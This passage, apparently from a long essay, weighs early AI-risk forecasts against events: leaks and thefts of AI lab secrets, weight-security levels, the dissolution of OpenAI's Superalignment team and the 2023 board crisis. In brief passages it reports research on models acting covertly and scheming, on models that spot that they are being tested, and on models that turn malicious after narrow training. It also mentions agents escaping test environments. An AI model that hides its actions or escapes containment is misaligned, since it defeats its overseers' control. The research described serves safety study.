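This strictness comes from his main scenario, in which one stolen copy could end the world before the leading project had aligned its own. He thought disaster was extremely likely even if only a few intelligence agencies or commercial spies got the code, because each government would have to work through the alignment debate for itself, at least one would get it wrong, and all of them would fear each other.

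Yudkowsky wrote about code and never mentioned weights, which are now the main concern. The code that trains a large language model is of limited use to a thief without the chips, data and money to repeat the training. The weights are the result of that training, so a thief who has them can skip it. When it announced its May 2025 security standard, Anthropic called weights the essence of a model's intelligence and capability. A thief could run the model on their own machines, where the lab can't monitor them, and could train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Yudkowsky had a similar fear about people removing the safeties from stolen code.

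Weights are in some ways easier to protect than code and ideas, because they form one very large file that few employees need to copy. But in 2017 Yudkowsky also wanted a project to guard any information from which somebody could recreate the code within about a year, so a lab could protect its weights perfectly and still fail his standard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American policy research institute RAND, lists 44 ways to steal the techniques behind AI progress. These techniques are spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a thief can pick up some of them from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

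### Leaks and thefts since 2023

Some AI companies' models have leaked without a break-in. About a week after Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, a member of the message board 4chan posted a file that let anyone download it. Vice reported that this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked an older Mistral model.

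Mistral's weights leaked from people the company had given them to, and Meta's very probably did too. One leaked copy was enough to make either model permanently public. But neither leak is good evidence about how well labs protect models they don't share.

In early 2023 a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their latest work, and took details of how the company designed its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the *New York Times* article that revealed the incident. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that executives told the whole staff in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the public or the FBI because, according to SecurityWeek's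 *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI*, the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and they believed he was a private individual acting alone.

The second reason is not very reassuring, as some employees worried that if a private hacker could get in, a foreign government could too. The forum held the sort of design knowledge that Yudkowsky had wanted projects to guard, so the intrusion was an operational security failure by his standard, even though the hacker did not steal a model.

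Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company had accused him of leaking. He said the alleged leak was a planning document on safety and security, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also said OpenAI had told him that it fired him rather than warning him because of the memo.

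OpenAI told the *New York Times* that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security. It also said it had dealt with the forum intrusion and told the board about it before he joined. Aschenbrenner had told Patel that a major security incident occurred some weeks after he wrote the memo, and that he then shared the memo with board members. If both accounts are accurate, he must have meant a different incident, which nobody has described publicly. Outsiders can't determine why OpenAI fired him, but the memo shows that at least one employee thought the company's security was too weak.

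The best-documented theft took place at Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, and the network cards that connect them. The department does not list model weights among the material he took. Meanwhile, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founding another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

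According to the 2024 indictment, Google found the uploads only at the end of December 2023, about 19 months after the first one, after learning that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. Prosecutors also said that while Ding was in China, an intern used Ding's badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

Ding's lawyer told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing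 AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

The case therefore doesn't prove that a state stole from a lab, although commentators often cite it as if it did. It shows that one employee could take secrets from Google for most of a year without being caught, even though Google has some of the industry's most experienced security staff.

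Other incidents of 2025 and 2026 involved less valuable material or remain allegations. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking secrets about its Grok models as he prepared to join OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers and train their own models on them. A month later Anthropic published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging mistake. In April it said it was investigating a report that outsiders had gone through a supplier's systems to use Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released only to selected organisations. Nobody has reported that any weights left Anthropic in these incidents.

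### What the labs say they can withstand

The usual standard for weight security is a set of five levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined for RAND in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They identified 38 ways to attack a lab and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each. A lab reaches a level if its defences would probably stop the attackers at that level.

| Level | Whom the defences should stop | Rough limit of the attacker's effort |
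|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who try many targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The same agencies pursuing a top priority | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

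Yudkowsky's "adequate" grade matches SL4 fairly well. He accepted that a government might succeed with an unusual effort, so his standard for outside attackers was lower than SL5, the highest level that security researchers now discuss, which is meant to stop such efforts. His demands about staff screening and isolated machines were severe, though.

Anthropic has described its defences in more detail than most labs. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) covers the measures the company activated with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. They are part of its responsible scaling policy (Anthropic, 2023), a set of published rules that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The security half of the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard is meant to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

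Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval for temporary access. Another control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At an illustrative rate of one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 18 days to copy a model the size of Kimi K3, which would give the lab time to notice. Anthropic called these limits preliminary and expected them to become tight enough only over time. Such limits may also help to contain the labs' own models, now that agents have broken out of test environments.

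The standard covers terrorists, organised criminals, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state programmes that attack many targets at once. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups with comparable skills. Anthropic excluded them because the standard is mainly meant to keep people with basic scientific training from using its models to make weapons, and because it expected further tests to confirm that a stolen model would not make the most capable states much more dangerous. That reasoning is coherent for a model like Claude Opus 4, but it would not satisfy Yudkowsky, who worried that a state would run a stolen AGI without understanding it.

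The standard also does not cover theft by some of Anthropic's own staff, because the company narrowed it eight days before activation. Until 14 May 2025, the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic described the revision as minor and recorded it in the policy's public change log.

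Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, welcomed the new protections but accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" so that it could meet its own requirements. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. The timing suggests that Anthropic would have struggled to meet the earlier wording. Nobody outside the company knows how many employees can request such access, so it is hard to tell how much the change matters. Ding's case suggests it might matter a good deal. He took documents rather than weights, but the amended standard may leave out insiders like him, engineers who work on the machines that train and run a lab's models.

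In February 2026, when Anthropic explained why it had rewritten the whole policy, it was more open about SL5, the top of the scale. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 is not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community. In April it reported that it had launched its "moonshot" research projects, some of which are meant to find new ways to stop the best-resourced attackers.

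Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommends protection at about SL4, but only for models that could fully automate AI research. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national programme to reach SL5 and warns that AI models will increasingly help weaker attackers too. If he is right, a lab will have to keep improving its defences just to stay at the same level.

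### Did security fall short?

On the public evidence, labs have fallen short of "adequate" security, as predicted. Anthropic says that its 2025 standard does not cover a state that targets the company. The standard describes isolated networks as something that "may be necessary" eventually, while Anthropic's models run on Amazon's cloud, the service Yudkowsky named. No other leading lab has publicly claimed that it could stop the routine operations of a major intelligence agency. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 companies an average of 17 per cent for the security of their model weights, but it scored only what the companies had disclosed, and labs keep some defences secret for good reasons. Still, a lab that had reached the 2017 standard would probably want its customers and governments to know.

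Security at the labs has improved a great deal. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had moved some of its most sensitive technology onto offline computers, added fingerprint checks, blocked outside connections by default and begun to vet its staff more strictly. The year before, it had put Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, on its board. Some of these are steps towards the measures on Yudkowsky's list. His grades don't measure this progress well, because most of it falls between a project safe from somebody's little brother and one safe from Russian intelligence, and he set no grade between the two.

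Somebody who held the commercial view would have made much the same forecast as he did, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. They would have expected the labs to protect their secrets about as well as other technology companies do, which is not well enough to stop a determined government. State hackers regularly break into large companies that have no interest in AGI. In early 2024 Microsoft, whose cloud OpenAI was using, admitted that Russian state hackers had read its senior executives' email and accessed some of its source code.

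Defenders of the labs also point out that none of the leading ones has publicly confirmed a theft of its best weights. This seems to be true if one sets aside LLaMA, which Meta was already handing out. How much it proves depends on how often such a theft would become public. Suppose that somebody starts with a 50 per cent chance that a state has stolen a leading lab's weights. If 80 per cent of such thefts became public, the silence should lower that estimate to about 17 per cent. If only 10 per cent did, it should fall to just 47 per cent. (All of these figures are illustrations except the arithmetic.)

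The known cases suggest that the lower rate of discovery is more realistic. Google took 19 months to find Ding's uploads, and he was not a professional spy. OpenAI kept the forum intrusion from the public for more than a year, until a newspaper found out. A state agency would take more care to avoid detection, and a lab that discovered a theft might have legal or commercial reasons to stay silent.

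There is some better evidence that no large theft has occurred, at least for the benefit of Chinese companies. If Anthropic's accusation of February 2026 is right, those companies ran thousands of fake accounts to learn from Claude's answers. They would have had much less reason to do this if they already had Claude's weights. An intelligence agency might still have stolen the weights and kept them to itself.

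### Would a leak be catastrophic?

Yudkowsky's claim that a leak would destroy the world can't be scored, because he was writing about a system that could destroy the world once somebody removed its safeties. No lab is known to have built such a system, and LLaMA was far too weak to test the claim.

The leak is relevant to a looser worry, common in 2023, that strong models would quickly do serious damage if their weights got out. Soon afterwards, *Runaway LLaMA* acknowledged that bad actors would use the model for spam, scams and propaganda, but said that earlier open projects had so far done much more good than harm. Companies have since released the weights of far more capable models, and no catastrophe has followed. This is modest evidence that the danger begins at a higher level of capability than some people feared, but it can't show that releasing weights is safe at every level.

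The spread of open-weight models also reduces what a thief stands to gain. In Yudkowsky's scenario, one project is years ahead, so a stolen copy gives an outsider something he could not otherwise get for a long time. In early 2026, open-weight models were only months behind, so a government that stole a lab's newest released model would have had it perhaps half a year before it could download an equivalent, though stealing an unreleased model could have gained it more. Perfect security would likewise have delayed that government by only about half a year.

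## OpenAI's alignment teams and the departures of safety staff

Aschenbrenner, who wrote the security memo, worked on a team OpenAI set up to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Within a year of the team's launch, OpenAI fired him, both of the team's leaders resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Critics of the labs often cite this episode, and it is the best-documented test of what the pessimists wrote about safety staff.

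### What the pessimists expected

Yudkowsky thought an "adequate" alignment mindset required a technical leader with practically unlimited political capital. He expected most projects to choose badly, because newcomers to the problem could not tell useful paranoia from an executive's empty statements about safety.

His lower grades assume that a lab will employ some safety staff. A project earns "token" if it has hired people who at least pretend to do technical alignment work, and "improving" if its safety group's output is neither obvious nor wrong. He expected the labs to give these people too little power and much of their work to miss the main problem.

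Soares also wanted more than a safety department. Besides giving standing to the people who spot warning signs, a lab had to make alignment work a central input into how it builds and deploys AGI, So8res wrote. He also complained that most existing alignment research was not even trying to engage with what he saw as the lethal problems. Bensinger made a similar complaint in 2022 in the comments on *Six Dimensions*. Nearly everyone working full-time on alignment, he wrote, relied on assumptions so optimistic that their research could not help if MIRI was right about the danger. (He did not exempt MIRI. Yudkowsky and Soares felt that their own past alignment research had failed.)

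Outsiders can partly check whether safety staff had power by looking at their budgets, the arguments they lost and how long they stayed. Checking the stronger claim, that safety work would be absent or fake, requires looking at what the researchers produced.

### The Superalignment team and the promised computing power

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. At the time, the company aligned its models largely by having people judge their answers, but people cannot reliably judge a system much smarter than they are. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), proposed building an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then using vast amounts of computing power to expand its work. The team would look for bad behaviour in the resulting model and deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI gave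 the team four years to solve the core technical problems.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, led the team. Sutskever was a co-founder, the chief scientist and a member of the board. At least formally, this gave the team the co-founder's standing that Coral had demanded in Yudkowsky's dialogue, though Yudkowsky would not have agreed that Sutskever had the necessary skill.

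OpenAI also promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. Compute is the computing power a lab uses to train and run models, and AI researchers can do little without it.

The team published its best-known result that December. Its researchers tested whether a weak supervisor could train a stronger system, because people might one day have to train systems more capable than themselves. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, including its mistakes. On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than its supervisor and often came close to GPT-3.5, but it did not reach its full ability.

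By then the team had in effect lost Sutskever. In November 2023 he had voted with the board to fire Altman, and he never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told *Fortune* that it never received anything close to a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team's share of the regular compute budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, was much smaller. When the team asked for extra chips between reviews, the leadership routinely refused. Bob McGrew, a vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

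According to the sources, Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. The phrase "political capital" sounds very much like Yudkowsky, though it is common in large organisations. Five sources said the compute shortage grew worse after the fight over Altman, but one said the team had been short from the start. If that person is right, a cofounder's standing was not enough to secure compute even while Sutskever still had it, which would make Coral's condition too weak.

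Four people who worked on or closely with the team estimated that it had received between 1 and 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute, according to a *New Yorker* investigation of April 2026 quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the company's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving the better hardware for work that made money, but OpenAI disputes this.

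The promise was vague enough that a breach is hard to measure. Nobody told the team whether it meant 20 per cent in each of four years, 5 per cent a year, or a token amount for three years and the bulk in the fourth. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, so it might have counted alignment research elsewhere in the company. An even split would have given the team 5 per cent of the July 2023 stock in the first year. The magazine's estimate is a share of OpenAI's total compute, which was growing. If, for illustration, the total had doubled by then, 1 to 2 per cent of it would equal 2 to 4 per cent of the 2023 stock. That is still below 5 per cent, but the shortfall is much smaller than a comparison of 20 with 1 or 2 implies.

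OpenAI does not seem to have offered this defence. According to the *New Yorker*, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the magazine that the commitment had been "a pretty effective retention tool". He had other reasons to feel ignored. In early 2024 Altman told an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in" on his plan to raise trillions of dollars for a chip venture, and Leike urged him not to give the false impression that it had been approved.

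### The resignations and OpenAI's reply

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, and Leike resigned within hours. Sutskever spoke warmly of the company as he left. Leike explained his resignation on X that Friday, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for quite some time, and that for months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. He thought OpenAI should put much more of its effort into security, monitoring, preparedness and alignment.

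OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was dissolving the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work. Altman publicly agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. In a longer post, he and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued for rigorous testing of each new model and a tight feedback loop between tests and improvements. They put less weight on theories about making far more powerful models safe in the future.

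That is a real disagreement about method, and many researchers would side with Altman and Brockman. Researchers can learn a good deal about alignment by fixing the faults of current models. But a preference for empirical work does not explain how OpenAI treated the Superalignment team, which ran experiments on large models and needed chips for them.

The anonymous sources deserve some caution because every research group wants more chips, and people who have just lost an internal dispute are not neutral about it. But Leike made the complaint under his own name. OpenAI did not respond to *Fortune*'s questions and has never shown publicly that it kept the promise.

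### The agreements that kept leavers quiet

The same week, Vox reported one reason so few people had criticised OpenAI on leaving. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company or even acknowledging that this restriction existed. Those who refused would forfeit their vested equity, shares they had already earned, which for many staff was most of what they owned.

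Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement and expected to lose about $1.7 million in equity as a result. Altman posted that he had not known about the provision that let OpenAI cancel vested equity, that he was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. Vox then published 2023 company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. Within days, OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the non-disparagement clause.

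If a safety researcher left OpenAI without complaint before May 2024, that is therefore not evidence that they were satisfied. Several who left quietly may have had concerns like Leike's. OpenAI used such terms most aggressively, but it was not the only lab to have them. In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a small number of the company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. Anthropic was removing them, and he promised that it would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

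### The teams that OpenAI broke up later

Miles Brundage led the AGI Readiness team, which advised OpenAI on how prepared it and the world were for AGI. In October 2024 he announced that he was leaving after six years, and OpenAI split up the team. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. Because he said he was leaving to publish more freely and be more independent, his departure is weaker evidence of conflict than Leike's.

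A month earlier, Altman had set up a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had recently moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". Despite its name, the team existed to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everybody, so its closure is weak evidence about technical alignment research, although commentators often count it with the other closures.

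OpenAI reorganised again in July 2026, putting safety and research under a new vice-president, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Gizmodo joked about how often OpenAI's safety leaders leave.

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. The Next Web printed the denial above its story, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and admitted that it should have asked for comment first. Both sides agree that senior staff in different teams now handle biological and cyber risks. OpenAI says that they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

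| Team | Task | What OpenAI did | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Aligning AI much smarter than people | Dissolved it in May 2024, ten months after launch | About 25 moved to other teams; several soon left |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on readiness for AGI | Split it up in October 2024 | Moved to other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | Disbanded it by February 2026 | Seven moved to other teams |
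| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | Divided the work by subject in July 2026; denies disbanding the team | Apparently nobody lost a job |

A company can dissolve a team and continue the team's work, and sometimes this helps. The Next Web points out that warnings filed with a central risk team can end up ignored, while specialists who sit with the engineers may catch problems sooner. Soares had asked for alignment work integrated with development, and merging safety and research might be a step towards that.

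The effect of having safety researchers report to managers who also have to deliver the next model depends on which takes priority when safety and delivery conflict. Those researchers may find it harder to argue for delay. However, OpenAI slowed a new model in August 2026 after finding that its cyber capabilities might be critical, which is some evidence that someone there could still impose a delay.

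Frequent reorganisation makes it hard for the head of a safety team to build influence, whatever the merits of each change. Preparedness had at least three heads in under three years. The latest, Dylan Scandinaro, came from Anthropic in February 2026 and ran the team for about five months before OpenAI moved him to work on the risks of AI that improves itself.

### How many people left

Lists of resignations can mislead because reporters notice when a safety leader quits but rarely report that one has stayed. A better test is to count a lab's safety staff and calculate what share of them left.

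Kokotajlo came closest to giving such a count, telling Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on the safety of AGI and only about 16 remained in August 2024. Goldman named eight who had left, among them Schulman and Collin Burns, lead author on the weak-supervisor experiment. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up", Kokotajlo said. He thought OpenAI was increasingly marginalising those who stayed, and described a chilling effect on attempts to publish research about AGI risk.

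SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers' careers, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI kept 67 per cent of its staff over two years, against 78 per cent at DeepMind and 80 per cent at Anthropic. As a rough comparison, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a year at OpenAI's rate. Kokotajlo's group lost about 14 in less than a year, so its members were leaving much faster than their colleagues.

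OpenAI also grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 in September 2024, so the AGI safety staff fell from roughly 4 per cent of the company to 1 per cent.

These figures depend on whom Kokotajlo, a former employee who had quit in protest, counted as AGI safety staff. The Superalignment team alone still had about 25 members in May 2024, so either people left very fast that summer or Kokotajlo stopped counting some who had been moved to other teams. He acknowledged that some former members were doing similar work elsewhere in the company. OpenAI also had other staff working on the safety of its current products. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, two prominent AI researchers who think AGI is decades away, would probably consider that a better use of staff than AGI safety.

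The departures of 2026 are harder to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four people from safety and related work who left that summer: Heidecke, Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. But OpenAI's second-in-command, its former chief operating officer and its chief revenue officer left at about the same time, and one of Axios' sources called the exits an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. A general shake-up before the share sale therefore explains a good deal of the safety departures.

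Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic in 2024, as did several of their former colleagues. They evidently thought they could do safety work at an AI lab, but not at OpenAI. This counts somewhat against the view that all the labs are alike in this respect. Their departures also weakened OpenAI's safety research more than the field's.

Anthropic has had departures too. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, resigned with an open letter warning that the world was in peril. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at the company, how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he gave few specifics. The letter shows that a senior safety researcher at the lab with the best reputation for safety was unhappy, but not that the company overruled him.

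xAI's safety team was small to begin with, and CNN reported in January 2026 that three people had left it in the preceding weeks. The next month, a former employee told *The Verge* that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. Musk replied that safety was everyone's job at the company, and that it did not need a fake, powerless department to reassure outsiders.

Google DeepMind's safety staff grew over the same period. Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan wrote in August 2024, in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, that their team had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and another 37 per cent so far that year, so it had nearly doubled in about twenty months. The team works on alignment and on tests for dangerous capabilities. A growing team may still lose arguments, and outsiders know much less about DeepMind's internal disputes than about OpenAI's.

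### The research that continued

OpenAI kept publishing alignment research after it dissolved the Superalignment team, and much of it followed the team's original plan. In June 2025, its researchers reported that some models trained on wrong answers in narrow subjects became malicious in other areas too. They traced much of this behaviour to a pattern inside the model resembling a villainous character, and showed that a little training on good answers could undo it. The 2023 announcement of the team had proposed both training misaligned models on purpose and searching models' internals for problems.

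A larger project dealt with scheming, in which a model hides what it is doing from the people in charge of it. Apollo Research, an independent group that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about rules against covert action before acting. In tests unlike the training situations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in one model, o3, and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent in the other. The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which explained part of the improvement.

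OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models for misaligned behaviour that summer and published the results. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute or how many people this research gets, so the output could come from a well-supported programme or from a small group with few resources.

### Power without research, and research without power

The claim that safety staff would lack power has proved partly correct across the labs. It was correct at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, when the company made an unusually specific promise to its alignment researchers, refused their requests for chips and lost both of their leaders within a year. There is less evidence about xAI, but it points the same way. The public record does not show that leaders at Google DeepMind or Anthropic deprived safety teams of resources, and at least some of OpenAI's unhappy researchers preferred Anthropic.

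Yudkowsky's full standard went unmet at OpenAI, but almost any company would fail it, so he deserves little credit for expecting that.

The commercial baseline also explains these events. Microsoft had about 30 people on its ethics and society team in 2020, cut the team to seven in October 2022 and eliminated it in March 2023, while it was adding OpenAI's models to its products. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team that November and moved most of the staff to product work. Anyone who had watched these cuts would have expected a team with no revenue to lose out when chips were scarce. The events at OpenAI are therefore about as likely under the commercial baseline as under the pessimists' account, which puts the likelihood ratio close to 1.

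The episode is much stronger evidence against the view of someone who took OpenAI at its word. Suppose, as a guess, that such a person had given a 10 per cent chance that the team would collapse within a year without getting its promised compute, and a pessimist had given 40 per cent. The likelihood ratio would be 4 in the pessimist's favour. Many people did take OpenAI at its word in July 2023, including, by Leike's account, some of those who stayed to do the work.

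The stronger claim, that safety work at the labs would be absent or fake, has not come true in the ordinary sense of those words. The research was real, and other scientists could examine its methods and dispute its results, although the 20 per cent promise looks like the kind of empty statement Yudkowsky warned about. If "fake" means that the work would fail to align a superintelligence, as Soares and Bensinger suspected, the claim cannot be judged yet, because nobody has a superintelligence to test the work on and the four years OpenAI gave its team do not end until July 2027.

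## OpenAI's board and the attempt to remove Sam Altman

Sutskever lost his influence at OpenAI after he and three other directors fired Altman in November 2023. They had the legal power to remove him as chief executive, but within five days Altman was back and three of the four had left the board. Yudkowsky had written about this kind of gap between formal and real power, though he expected the danger to come from other people.

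### Legal and practical control

Under "trustworthy command", Yudkowsky asked who controlled a project's intellectual property, including any running AGI, both legally and in practice. A project earned the grade "token" by keeping both kinds of control away from people who reject the idea of aligning AGI or who want an AGI in every household. He thought OpenAI would fail to earn even this grade if Musk, who held a single board seat, could in practice sway a majority of the board.

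Yudkowsky's "improving" level required a contract that took control of the technology away from the board and gave it to the researchers who understood alignment. For "adequate", he wanted measures for erasing the disks in case the board suddenly decided to open-source the AI. Both examples treat the board as a threat and the technical staff as the protection against it. Elsewhere he warned against relying on a mission statement, or on "a fragile political balance" between morally humble leaders and others.

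In its announcement of Altman's departure, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit's board as the governing body for everything OpenAI did, with a duty to advance its mission. Most directors had no financial stake in the company, and Microsoft, which invested $10 billion in 2023, had no seat. Legal control therefore lay mostly with people who had no financial reason to hurry, but the company depended on Microsoft's money and computers.

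By that November the board had shrunk to six people. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The independent directors and Sutskever together had a majority.

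### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November the four directors announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. They also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay in his job, but he quit the same day. Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and two colleagues were leaving too, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

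Murati became interim chief executive and pushed for Altman's return. On 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article in Andrew Ng's newsletter. The directors also met Anthropic to discuss a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever was "not excited" about the idea.

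Microsoft then offered to take Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them into a new subsidiary. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Many also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Sutskever signed too, and later testified that he did so to try to save the company from destruction (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

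At a meeting after the firing, executives told the directors that OpenAI would not survive without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied that it would be consistent. This is a defensible reading of the nonprofit's duty, since the board answered to humanity and not to the company, but it had little chance of persuading people who could all have jobs at Microsoft within days.

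Late on 21 November the directors agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first. Microsoft soon gained the right to a non-voting observer.

### The review and the testimony

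The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine what had happened. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary but not the full report. According to the summary, the lawyers found that the old directors had removed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. They found that the directors had stated their reasons accurately and acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to the summary, the directors had also acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. O'Brien and Hadero report that Taylor told reporters the old board had acted in good faith and had not expected the instability that followed.

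The board then gave Altman his seat back and elected three more directors, all with experience running large organisations. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, later testified that she had worried the directors who joined after the crisis lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

The review is less credible because Taylor and Summers got their board seats through the agreement that restored Altman, and because outsiders cannot compare its summary with the full report.

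Former directors gave their account under oath in the lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). She described a "pattern of behavior" with no single cause, which included resistance to the board's oversight. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

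Shivon Zilis, a board member when ChatGPT came out, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that nobody had communicated with it about the release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness, but her account agrees with Toner's.

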